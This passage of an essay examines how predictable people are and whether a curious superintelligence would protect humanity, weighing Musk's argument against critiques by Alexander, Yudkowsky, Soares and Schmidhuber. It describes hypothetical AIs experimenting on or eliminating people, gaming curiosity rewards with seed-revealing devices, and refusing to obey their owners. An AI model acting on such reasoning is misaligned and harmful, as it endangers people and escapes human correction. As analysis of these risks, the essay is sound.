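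CORE also suggests that laboratory behaviour can be described much more briefly than a 70-billion-parameter model would imply. In Schmidhuber's terms, finding such a description is a large step of compression progress and leaves less for later steps. However, CORE left much unexplained. When Binz and Schulz had it act as a participant, it reproduced all 11 of the exploration effects they tested, but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement. Those tasks depend on what people know from outside the laboratory, and CORE has only had data from experiments.

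Making AI assistants more capable may not make them better models of people. Oh and Gobet cite evidence from the Psych-201 project that training a language model to be an assistant makes its behaviour less human. But the assistant could still contain a lot of information about people, so this is weak evidence about how well it could predict them if asked to.

### Where people go and how their lives turn out

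People's daily movements are among the easiest things to predict about them. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. They used how well each person's record could be compressed to estimate how many bits it would take to specify the person's location in the next hour, given all their previous locations. The typical estimate was about 0.8 bits, compared with about 6 if people had chosen at random among the places they visited.

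To turn bits into a ceiling on accuracy, the researchers used Fano's inequality. The best possible success rate, Π, satisfies

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) · log₂(N − 1)

where S is the number of bits and N is the number of places the person visits. H(Π) is the information in learning whether the forecast was right, and the last term is the most information needed to correct it when it was wrong. For someone with 64 places and an S of 0.8 bits, Π comes out at 93%, which is the average that Song and colleagues reported.

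Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. If someone moves three times a day, guessing "same place as last hour" is right for 21 hours out of 24, or 88% of the time, without any knowledge of where they go. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) looked at moves instead of hours and found that 20–25% of them were to places the person had never been. Knowing where a person has been doesn't help predict those moves, although a map and a list of their friends might.

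Predicting a life is much harder. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, 2020), 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, gathered from the child's birth to age nine.

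The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries got about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical size of an error by only 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

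The challenge doesn't prove that the rest was chance, because its teams used the methods of 2017, had only a few thousand families to learn from, and had no data from after the child turned nine. Lundberg and other researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that such outcomes would often be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms, partly because events in the intervening years matter. Someone who observed a family continuously would know about those events, but that is different from having predicted them when the child was nine.

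Even perfect knowledge of individuals might not be enough to predict which fashions catch on in a society. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 48 unknown songs and over 14,000 people. In eight separate groups, people could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The groups began under the same conditions but ended up with different hits. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but early luck decided much of how the rest did. The variation between groups indicates a kind of noise ceiling for a society, which can rarely be measured because real history can't be rerun.

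### Forecasts that people can defy

Unlike planets, people can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it. Suppose that 80% of a town would go to the beach on Saturday if there were no forecast, and that each percentage point of predicted attendance keeps 0.6 points away:

attendance = 80 − 0.6 × forecast

If the local paper predicts 80%, only 32% will go. But if it predicts 50%, then 50% will go and the forecast will be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists in a wide range of such cases, as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast instead of jumping.

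Yes-or-no forecasts about one person don't have this property. If a stubborn woman always does the opposite of what the paper predicts, any forecast it publishes about whether she'll go or stay at home will be false. But a forecaster who knows how stubborn she is can easily predict her in private, for example by announcing that she'll go and writing "she'll stay at home" in a sealed envelope. So defiance limits which forecasts can be both public and correct, but it doesn't show that anything about people is unpredictable.

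People can make themselves harder to predict by letting a coin decide, and then even a forecast they never see will be wrong half the time. But a curious forecaster would have nothing to learn from the coin. When people defy forecasts, the forecaster has more to learn only if their reactions have patterns it hasn't found yet, or if they keep inventing new ways to react.

### New behaviour that a modeller could learn from

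An unpredictable person may have less to teach a modeller than a fairly predictable one. Suppose that a woman has eight possible lunches. If she picks at random every day, each lunch carries 3 bits of surprise, and none of them helps to predict the next. If instead she picks a new favourite at random on the first of each month and eats it every working day, a modeller who knows the habit receives only 3 bits a month, or about 0.15 bits a day. Those 3 bits improve its forecasts for the rest of the month. She is 20 times as predictable as she would be if she chose at random every day, but she keeps producing something to learn. (A modeller that wanted to know only her general habits could treat each new favourite as noise, like the cards in the corridor.)

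Technology, culture and institutions similarly change the habits of millions of people at once. A change in the tax year shifts when people sell their shares, and a new app can change how they meet their partners. Such changes can make a working model inaccurate. Google's Flu Trends service estimated flu cases from what people searched for, and *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks starting in August 2011. One likely reason is that Google had kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for. The relationship between searches and flu had changed, and much of the resulting error was reducible, since combining the searches with recent official figures gave better estimates.

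Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) gives an argument that nobody could learn all such changes in advance. The growth of knowledge affects history, and nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow, since that would mean having discovered it already. This is sound for the content of a discovery, but forecasters can often predict a discovery's rough effects. The argument is also weaker for a modeller that makes discoveries before people do. Such a modeller might know about a new technology years before it changed anyone's life, and have only people's reactions left to learn.

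Most new behaviour reuses old behaviour. Somebody who switches from phone calls to messages probably still contacts the same friends, for mostly the same reasons. A model that had already learned those friendships could pick up the rest from a few examples, so a big visible change may contain very little new information. Even if people keep changing, an ideal agent that starts with finite uncertainty can expect to learn only a limited amount. The numbers needed to tell whether real people come anywhere near that limit don't appear to exist.

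| Quantity | Closest measurement so far |
|---|---|
| How much of the remaining error about human behaviour in general is reducible | Rough ceilings for particular surveys, experiments and phone records |
| How many bits of new, learnable patterns people produce each year | None |
| How fast the best AI models' error about people is still falling in everyday life | Learning curves on collections of experiments |
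| How much less predictable people become when they learn of forecasts about them | Theory, and examples from particular markets and elections |

Whether a modeller that had caught up with people would stay interested in them depends most on how quickly people produce new patterns. Researchers could estimate this rate for at least a few kinds of behaviour by training one model on choices people made up to 2020 and an otherwise identical model on the same number of choices up to 2025, then testing both on choices from 2026. If the newer model needed 0.02 fewer bits per choice, that difference would be a rough measure of how much people's behaviour had changed in five years. The test would miss any changes that neither model could represent, and it would measure important changes, such as a new law, in the same units as trivial ones, such as a passing joke.

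## Would an AI that finds humans interesting protect them?

AI models still have plenty to learn about people, so a curious AI could find them interesting for some time. Elon Musk thinks this interest would make it safe. But an AI could be curious about people without caring about them, and even while its interest lasted, it might satisfy that curiosity in ways that killed them.

### Musk's argument

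Musk presented the idea in July 2023, in an online talk about his new AI company, xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. Scott Alexander criticised the plan a few days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He quotes two more of Musk's reasons, that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and that an AI trained to be good might flip into the exact opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of such flips.

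The idea is older than xAI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art and science (The New Atlantis, 2009). Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Taking the AI's Perspective* (If Anyone Builds It) that Schmidhuber has argued in papers and interviews that AI would by default be fascinated by humans and protective of them, though he also expects AIs to lose interest in life eventually.

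Fortune (2025) reports that when Musk launched the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he was still asking whether an intelligence far beyond our own would be "bad or good for humanity". He gave the fullest version of his argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk said that to fulfil xAI's mission of understanding the universe, an AI would have to find out where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue. Killing everyone, he argued, would free up enough resources for only a few more robots, all much like the ones it already had, and the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity".

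Musk relies on the AI's values because he doesn't expect people to stay in control. He thinks it unlikely that humans will be in charge in ten years, and didn't dispute a 10–20% risk that AI will wipe them out, according to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of his July 2026 interview with *The Economist*. He repeated the case for curiosity to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview released in October 2026. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation on the Chinese site Huxiu, he argues that a human society spread over several planets contains far more information than a dead universe.

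His argument depends on three claims:

- A powerful AI would be curious, meaning that it would want to learn things for their own sake.
- Humans would be among the most interesting things it could study.
- The best way for it to satisfy its curiosity about humans would be to keep them alive and free.

When Patel pressed him, Musk said that these were "only probabilities". If you gave the first claim a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others a 70% chance if the ones before it were true, the whole argument would have a 34% chance of holding. (Humans might also survive for other reasons.)

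### Would a powerful AI be curious?

Any capable agent has to find things out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, that it could do so without enjoying discovery, by calculating the value of information:

value of information = expected result if the agent looks before deciding − expected result if it decides without looking

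Suppose a site has a 30% chance of containing ore worth 100 and a 70% chance of being barren, in which case digging loses 50. The expected result of digging without a survey is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the agent wouldn't dig and would get nothing. With a reliable survey, it would dig only if there was ore, for an expected result of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it would pay up to 30 for the survey. If it already had all the ore it could use, it wouldn't pay anything for a survey, even if the rocks looked strange.

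Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth checking. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can calculate the benefit of looking into an odd patch of dirt, which might hide treasure. The agent might investigate every strange noise, but discoloured ground only when that took little time or effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. For a long time people were happy to believe that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students today are often bored by the much more useful mathematics of lightning.

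An AI like this would study people only while what it learned could affect its plans. It might study them very closely, especially if they could still switch it off. But a general also studies the enemy's army closely and would be glad to see it disappear, so close study wouldn't show that the AI wanted to protect people.

In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou makes a case for machine boredom. He describes boredom as a function that signals when a situation isn't engaging enough and pushes the agent to do something else. Without it, an agent that directs its own learning might learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle. If boredom is just this function, any machine that performs it gets bored.

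Elpidorou gives good reasons to think that autonomous learners need something that serves the same function as boredom. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems to. An agent that uses the value-of-information calculation would also stop relearning a fact it already knows, because relearning it can't change the agent's decisions. Elpidorou doesn't show that autonomous learners would value novelty for its own sake, which Musk's argument requires.

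Training might still produce such a drive. A program that has barely started learning can't calculate the value of information very well, and crude bonuses for novelty have helped agents learn games like *Montezuma's Revenge*. The habit of seeking novelty could last unless the AI later replaced it with calculating the value of information. But copies of an AI can share what they discover, so each copy may need less curiosity than an animal that has to learn everything in one lifetime.

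It would also be hard to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Alexander points out that reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI might pass every test of curiosity by discovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons, while its real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children make the world more complicated.

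Patel raised a related problem. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union must have sought the truth in their physics, but few people would have wanted them to become more powerful. Musk replied that some were trapped, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. That may be a fair defence of von Braun, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a person's curiosity about rockets is very weak evidence of what they would let the rockets be used for.

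If Elpidorou is right, curiosity could make an AI dangerous by leaving it prone to boredom. He notes that bored people have set forests on fire, stolen a tank and given themselves electric shocks, and he suggests that a superintelligent AI in confinement would also need entertainment. Musk similarly told Patel that it might be unwise to make Tesla's cars too intelligent because they could get bored.

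### What would humans have to compete with?

Musk mostly compares humans with rocks, but Patel asked why an AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever else it could make out of the same matter. Musk answered that more copies of the same robot would add very little. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about variety could just make its robots different from each other.

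To rank high, humans would have to be more interesting than the best alternative, and that depends on how the AI measures interest.

| What the AI finds rewarding | What might beat watching humans |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | A screen of white noise |
| Novelty by visit count | A machine that keeps making new arrangements of anything at all |
| Compression progress | Devices that show the AI a complicated pattern, then explain it |
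| Information gain about the laws of nature | A giant particle accelerator |
| Empowerment | Anything that is easier to control than people |

Alexander expects that most formal definitions of curiosity would have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but that people would find very dull. He also gives the example of the accelerator, and imagines the AI taking the Earth apart to build it.

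### Devices that reveal their own secrets

Yudkowsky raised the problem with compression progress in 2009, during the questions after Schmidhuber's talk. Moshe Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the same idea to Steve Rayhawk and works through the mathematics. An agent that wants compression progress could build a device that does the following:

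1. It picks a seed, a secret random number of, say, 256 binary digits.
2. It feeds the seed into a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a long stream of digits.
3. It shows the agent the stream. The agent can't find a pattern, so it needs one bit to record each digit.
4. It reveals the seed. The agent can now replace its whole record of the stream with the seed and the generator's short program.

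If the stream is a gigabyte long, or 8 billion bits, the agent's reward is almost 8 billion bits. The device then picks a new seed and starts again.

For comparison, suppose the agent watches 8 billion people make 10,000 choices each per day, and each day improves its model enough to save 0.1 bits on each of that day's choices. That assumption is generous, since the last doubling of the training data for Oh and Gobet's largest model saved only about 0.012 bits per choice. The agent would gain 8 trillion bits a day from humanity. It would gain the same amount in 17 minutes from a single device that produced a gigabyte a second.

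An AI gets more reward from watching people if each discovery also applies to old records, because Schmidhuber's formula counts the bits saved on the entire history. A discovery that saved 0.1 bits on every choice made in the past ten years would produce a reward of about 29 quadrillion bits. But a thousand devices could produce the same reward in about an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a scheme could satisfy the AI "thousands or millions of times more per second" than keeping people around to talk to.

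The trick works only on a learner with limited computing power. Looks points out that an unlimited learner could try every possible seed after seeing the beginning of the stream, and keep the one that fitted. It would have a short description of the whole stream before the device revealed anything, so the reveal would earn it no reward. If the measure of description length also counts the logarithm of the running time, an n-bit seed adds about n + log₂ n bits to the measure when the learner has to search for it, and n bits when the device reveals it. For a 256-bit seed, the reward for the reveal would be about 8 bits.

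No real computer could carry out that search. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit seeds. Trying them all at a trillion trillion guesses a second would take around 10⁵³ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A real agent therefore has to store each stream in full until it learns the seed, and it gets the full reward every time. According to Looks, Schmidhuber meant his principle for such limited agents.

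The agent would soon learn that the devices always reveal their seeds, but that wouldn't make them boring. They are like Schmidhuber's red boxes, where the agent knows there will be a pattern it can learn but doesn't know which one.

A designer might be able to block this trick. The reward compares an old compressor with a new one on the same history, which includes the revealed seed. If the old compressor could look ahead in the history and already had a rule for using any seed it found, it would shorten the stream just as well as the new one, and the reward would be zero. A compressor that reads the history in order can't do this, since the seed comes after the stream. But the designer would also have to block every other trick, including any that only a superintelligence would think of.

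Looks suggests weighting compression progress differently for each kind of data, with some reward for learning about books or faces and none for pseudorandom streams. That could move humans up the ranking. But the designer would then be programming a preference for human things into the AI, and Musk had hoped that curiosity would make programming values in unnecessary. The AI might also prefer to make its own faces and books.

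Musk could reply that he never proposed Schmidhuber's formula. An AI that truly wanted to understand the universe wouldn't bother with seeds that its own devices made up, because it would learn nothing about the universe from them. I think this answers the objection about the devices, but it creates another problem, which Mowshowitz points out. Musk sometimes says that the AI wants to understand the universe and sometimes that it wants to see interesting things happen. If it only wants to understand, it would have an easier time with fewer complicated things around, and the easiest way for it to know where humanity is going would be to make sure that humanity had no future.

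The AI might keep humans even if something else gave it more reward. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving people the Earth's share. If each additional device was worth less to it than the one before, it would probably keep humans for variety, as Musk suggests. But Schmidhuber's formula counts the billionth bit as much as the first, so an agent that simply adds up its reward would gain by converting the Earth too, unless the conversion lost it more reward than it added.

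### Learning about people at their expense

Even if humans did turn out to be the most interesting thing available, a curious AI might still harm them. Alexander gives the example of fruit flies, which interest many researchers but seldom benefit from that interest. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer in order to compare them, or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see how they react.

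Experiments like these could teach an AI things it couldn't learn by watching people. For example, people with many friends may live longer because friendship is good for them, or because healthy people find it easier to keep friends. An AI could find out which by separating a random half of the population from their friends. Human researchers would consider this monstrous, but an AI motivated only by curiosity would have no reason not to do it.

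An AI that was curious about human nature in general could also learn most of it from a tiny fraction of humanity. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3 points. These margins are practically the same for a population of 8 million as for one of 8 billion.

Alexander suggests that the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations. If crude simulations were good enough and took less computing power, it would use those. They would be like the residents in the computer game *SimCity*, who have only the traits that affect the traffic. He doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he doesn't expect the AI to care.

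An AI could also keep records instead of people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains in amber, or keep a file describing how people's atoms used to be arranged. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网 translated, Musk proposed storing backups of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He wants them as insurance for civilisation, and hopes that a superintelligence would watch over humans. But better backups would also reduce the information an AI would lose by killing everyone.

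### Reasons to leave people alone

The best reply is that a record contains only the past. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, nobody could have predicted which songs would become most popular in a group, even with a perfect record of how that group began. An AI that wanted to know what humanity will do next would have to let humanity do it.

Simulations have a similar weakness. If an AI could simulate everything about people that interested it, it would have almost nothing left to learn about them. Until then, its simulations would leave out the things it hadn't understood, and it would need real people to check the simulations against.

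This reply works less well against exact copies. An AI might be able to scan a brain and run the copy without understanding it, just as you can copy and run a program without being able to read its code. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody and vaporise the originals. The copies' history would soon differ from the one people would have had. Whether the AI minded would depend on whether it was curious about humanity in particular or about anything sufficiently like it.

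An AI could also spoil what it observes by interfering with it. A biologist who wants to know how wild birds behave watches them from a hide, because they would behave differently in a cage. Similarly, people kept in tanks would reveal little about how a free society develops, and people who heard the AI's forecasts might defy them. Unlike the other replies, this one gives a curious AI a reason to leave people free as well as alive.

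Unfortunately, it is also a reason not to help them. Curing a disease would change a society's natural course, just as starting an epidemic would. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. They wanted to see how the disease developed, so they left the men untreated even after penicillin had become the standard cure. An AI could also leave one population undisturbed and experiment on another.

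A patient AI would have one more reason to be careful, because it can't undo an extinction. Suppose destroying humanity now would give it knowledge worth 10, but there is a 1% chance that it will later have a question worth 5,000 that only a living human society can answer. Keeping humanity is then worth 50 on average, so the AI should wait. This argument works even for an AI that values information only for its usefulness. But I made up the numbers, and if the chance were 0.1%, the same AI would destroy humanity. It also wouldn't need to keep everybody, since a few million people might be enough to answer the question.

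### Curiosity as one value among several

Alexander likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as that isn't "the whole alignment strategy". Many medical researchers are intensely curious about the human body and never harm anyone to learn about it, but they also have compassion and work under laws and ethics committees.

Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and in the *Tablet* interview he suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of all humans. An AI with both kinds of goal might add them up, as agents with intrinsic and extrinsic reward do:

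reward = knowledge gained + w · human welfare

Here w is the weight the AI gives to welfare. If an experiment would bring 50 units of knowledge and cost people 10 units of welfare, the AI would refuse only if w was greater than 5. The more the AI valued knowledge, the greater w would have to be to protect people. Curiosity could still help an AI that cared about people find out what they need, but they would be safe because it cared about them.

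Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI built mainly to be curious would have no reason to obey. Developers can also test obedience on ordinary office work long before an AI becomes dangerous, but it is less clear how they would test a desire to understand the universe. Musk would probably answer that people can't expect to command something a million times more intelligent than they are. But in that case, they also couldn't correct the AI if he were wrong about curiosity.

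## Would that protection last once humans are well modelled?

Musk's argument depends on the AI staying interested in people. Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest but thinks people will still be safe, because it will then leave them alone.

### Fascinated, then bored

Schmidhuber made the forecast in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. He wrote that life will continue to fascinate some AIs, at least until they have understood it completely, but that most will be more interested in space, which has far more energy and material for building robots. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs will be curious scientists, so at first they will want to understand life and the civilisation they came from. Once they understand it, they will lose interest, "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands". Their best source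 of new information will then be other AIs, which he said gives humans "some sort of protection through lack of interest". Teslarati quotes him as saying that he talked to Musk for hours and tried to calm his fears with this argument.

"Anybody" is too strong, because many adults in the monster game kept choosing the family they had already mastered. But an AI built to seek compression progress would behave as Schmidhuber describes.

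In later interviews, he mostly keeps to this forecast. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) predicted that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, though he guessed that only specialist "AI historians" would want the details. According to the episode description for Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), such AIs would also be motivated to protect life, but would care more about other AIs and expanding into space. That motivation could outlast their curiosity, but the description doesn't explain where it would come from.

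In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (July 2026), the interviewer read out an old remark of his that people who stay human "for nostalgic reasons" won't help to shape the world. Schmidhuber said he still believed this, and that if people could upload their minds to computers, the enhanced minds would ignore those who kept their old abilities. He didn't repeat the prediction that AIs would lose interest in life, but if they did, they would ignore people too.

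Scott Alexander also expects a curious AI to move on, but he is much less optimistic about the result. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that even if the AI helped people flourish because it found flourishing interesting, it would eventually know a lot about flourishing and want to learn something else. He compares this to scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats out of curiosity, then went back to experiments such as timing how long trapped rats struggle before they drown. Alexander also suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might decide that intelligent lizard-people sounded more interesting, even if it didn't find humans boring.

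### When something else becomes more interesting

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose that an AI measures what it learns in units of some kind. Studying humans yields 1,000 units in the first year, and this amount halves every two years as the AI gets to know them. People also keep changing, which adds 5 new units a year. After t years, the yearly yield from humans is

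yield = 1,000 · 2^(−t/2) + 5

If the AI used the same resources for something else, such as building and studying new kinds of AI, it would learn 20 units a year. It learns far more than that from studying humans at first, but only about 36 units a year after ten years and just under 21 after twelve. A few weeks later, the rate drops below 20, and an AI that cared only about learning would switch.

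At that point, about 1.5% of what the AI could learn about humans at the start is still left, and humans still produce something new every year. If the AI had no better alternative, it would go on studying them forever. So the protection can end while the AI is still interested in people, and how long it lasts depends at least as much on the alternatives as on the people.

| Change to the example | When the AI switches |
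|---|---|
| None | After 12 years |
| Humans yield ten times as much at the start | After 19 years |
| The yield halves every four years instead of two | After 24 years |
| The alternative yields 200 units a year | After 5 years |
| Humans generate 15 new units a year | After 15 years |
| Humans generate 20 or more new units a year | Never |

It makes surprisingly little difference how complicated people are to begin with. Ten times as much to learn buys less than seven extra years, because the yield shrinks by a constant factor. The only change to the human side that makes the protection permanent is a high enough rate of new material. (Poor alternatives would also do it. If nothing else yielded more than 5 units a year, the AI would never switch.)

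In the example, the AI must keep or give up humanity as a whole. Suppose instead that a million people, living on a thousandth of the resources, would generate 4 of the 5 new units. Keeping them would reduce what the AI learns elsewhere by only 0.02 units a year. Keeping the other eight billion would reduce it by almost 20 units and add only 1. The AI could then have a good reason to preserve humanity for ever as a population of a million, but no reason to preserve the other eight billion people now alive.

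### People keep changing

One reply is that humans keep changing, so there seems to be plenty left to learn about them. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is easy to say which jobs machines will destroy but hard to predict the new ones, and asked who, 200 years ago, would have predicted people making money as YouTube bloggers. He thinks people will go on inventing jobs like this, most of which involve dealing with other people in new ways.

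But most new behaviour reuses old behaviour. An AI that already understood how people compete for attention might need only a few facts about online video to predict most of what bloggers do. Without measurements, nobody can say whether the real figure for humanity is closer to 5 units a year or to 500.

People would also have to stay ahead of the competition. Schmidhuber expects trillions of different types of AI, competing and changing in ways that humans can't follow. If he is right, the alternative in the example would grow beyond 20 units a year, and human culture would have to produce new material faster and faster to keep its place.

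An AI could also make people produce novelty faster. If humans generated 5 units of novelty a year and it wanted 20, it could introduce disruptive technologies or start new religions. This would keep humans interesting for longer but might kill many of them, so it would be another form of the harmful study that a curious AI might carry out anyway.

### Extinction can't be undone

Another reply is that a sensible AI would keep humans in case it needed them later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the logic in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a planner can build on wild land but can't restore it afterwards, and expects to learn more about what the land is worth. Leaving the land wild then has an extra value, which economists call a form of option value, because the planner can decide later with better information.

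Suppose humans now yield the AI in the example about 5 units a year, and the alternative yields 20. In ten years the AI will find out whether human culture is about to take off. There is a 10% chance that humans will then start to yield 100 units a year, and a 90% chance that they will stay at 5.

1. If the AI had to choose now, once and for all, it would get rid of the humans. From year ten on, they would yield an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 units a year, which is less than 20.
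2. If it waits and then picks whichever is better, it will get an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 units a year.
3. Waiting costs it 15 units a year for ten years, or 150 units in total. The average gain afterwards is 8 units a year, so the wait pays for itself in about 19 years.

If human culture had only a 1% chance of taking off, the expected gains from waiting would take nearly 190 years to make up for the losses, but an AI that planned for millennia should still wait. Option value is therefore a serious argument for keeping humans, and it is stronger for more patient AIs.

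In nine cases out of ten, the AI in this example gets rid of the humans ten years later. Waiting has option value only while the AI expects to learn something that could change its mind. An AI that could already forecast what people would become has no reason to wait. So this protection also weakens as the AI's model of people improves, although it may last much longer than the AI's interest in what people are doing today. It could last indefinitely if the AI always thought it might be wrong about them and gave up almost nothing by waiting.

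The AI might also find a way to keep the option of studying humans that uses fewer resources. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep frozen samples of the virus more than 40 years later. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying them, partly because researchers may still need them. An AI could similarly keep human embryos and a large library. It would lose the continuity of human culture, since people raised by machines from a library wouldn't be the society that wrote the books. Whether that loss mattered to the AI would depend on which questions it expected to investigate.

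### A rounding error

Perhaps the AI would be so rich that it wouldn't bother to take anything from humans. If the Earth's share of the Sun's energy yields 20 units a year in the example, the other two billion shares would yield about 40 billion. The AI would give up 15 units a year to keep humans, which is less than one part in two billion of that total.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that an agent may refuse to give up even a trivial share of its resources for something it doesn't want. He compared the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion. That share would be $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

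The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough to save them because sparing them would take so little of its resources. Arnault's example fits his argument too. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, Arnault's family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral because they valued it. Both arguments seem right on the point they share, which is that an AI needs some wish to protect people, but a slight one is enough when protecting them takes few resources. Past the switching point, curiosity can't provide that wish, since an AI that wants only to learn would learn slightly more without humans.

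The AI would also have limited resources at first. Its first factories and power stations would presumably be on Earth, and for a while the resources that humans use could be a large part of everything it could reach. In the example, the AI switches after twelve years. If it took thirty years to spread through the solar system, it would have lost interest in humans long before the resources they use became a small part of what it could reach.

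### Ants and frogs

Schmidhuber's argument doesn't depend on the AI being generous, as long as it goes away. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares humans to ants. People are smarter than ants and not very interested in them, but they don't try to kill them all. He says ants still far outnumber humans and have a comparable total weight.

He is right about the number of ants but overstates their weight a little. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. Together they contain about a fifth as much carbon as humanity. Ants in general have survived human indifference very well.

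Frogs were a worse example for Schmidhuber to choose, because frogs and other amphibians are in more danger than birds or mammals. When the interviewer in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) asked whether AIs could exterminate humans, as happened to the Neanderthals, he said no, because people are much smarter than frogs and "there are lots of frogs out there". But people have endangered many amphibians, almost always without wanting to. Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues reviewed about 8,000 amphibian species in 2023 and classed 41% as threatened with extinction, most commonly because people were destroying their habitat. Trade has also spread a fungus that kills amphibians. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked it to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which are probably extinct.

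In the same answer, Schmidhuber concedes that people have exterminated many species by accident, including some they didn't know about. He then repeats that at least there won't be a war like the ones in films. That may be so, but humans could die out without a war, as the Xerces blue did. This butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco and died out in the 1940s, after the city had built over most of the dunes.

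Cases like this are typical. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found in its 2019 global assessment that changes in land use had done more damage to nature on land since 1970 than anything else. It estimated that about a million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction.

Ants do well partly because they are small and can nest under a pavement. There are also well over 10,000 species of ant, so ants as a group can thrive while some species disappear. Humans are a single species and, more like the frogs, depend on particular conditions, including farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures.

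Some evidence also supports Schmidhuber's side. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, people left a large area around the reactor. Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues (2015) counted animals in the Belarusian part of it and found about as many elk, deer and wild boar as in nearby nature reserves, and more than seven times as many wolves. For the wolves, the benefit of people's absence apparently outweighed the harm from radiation. If AIs emigrated and took nothing from the Earth, their indifference might protect humans just as well.

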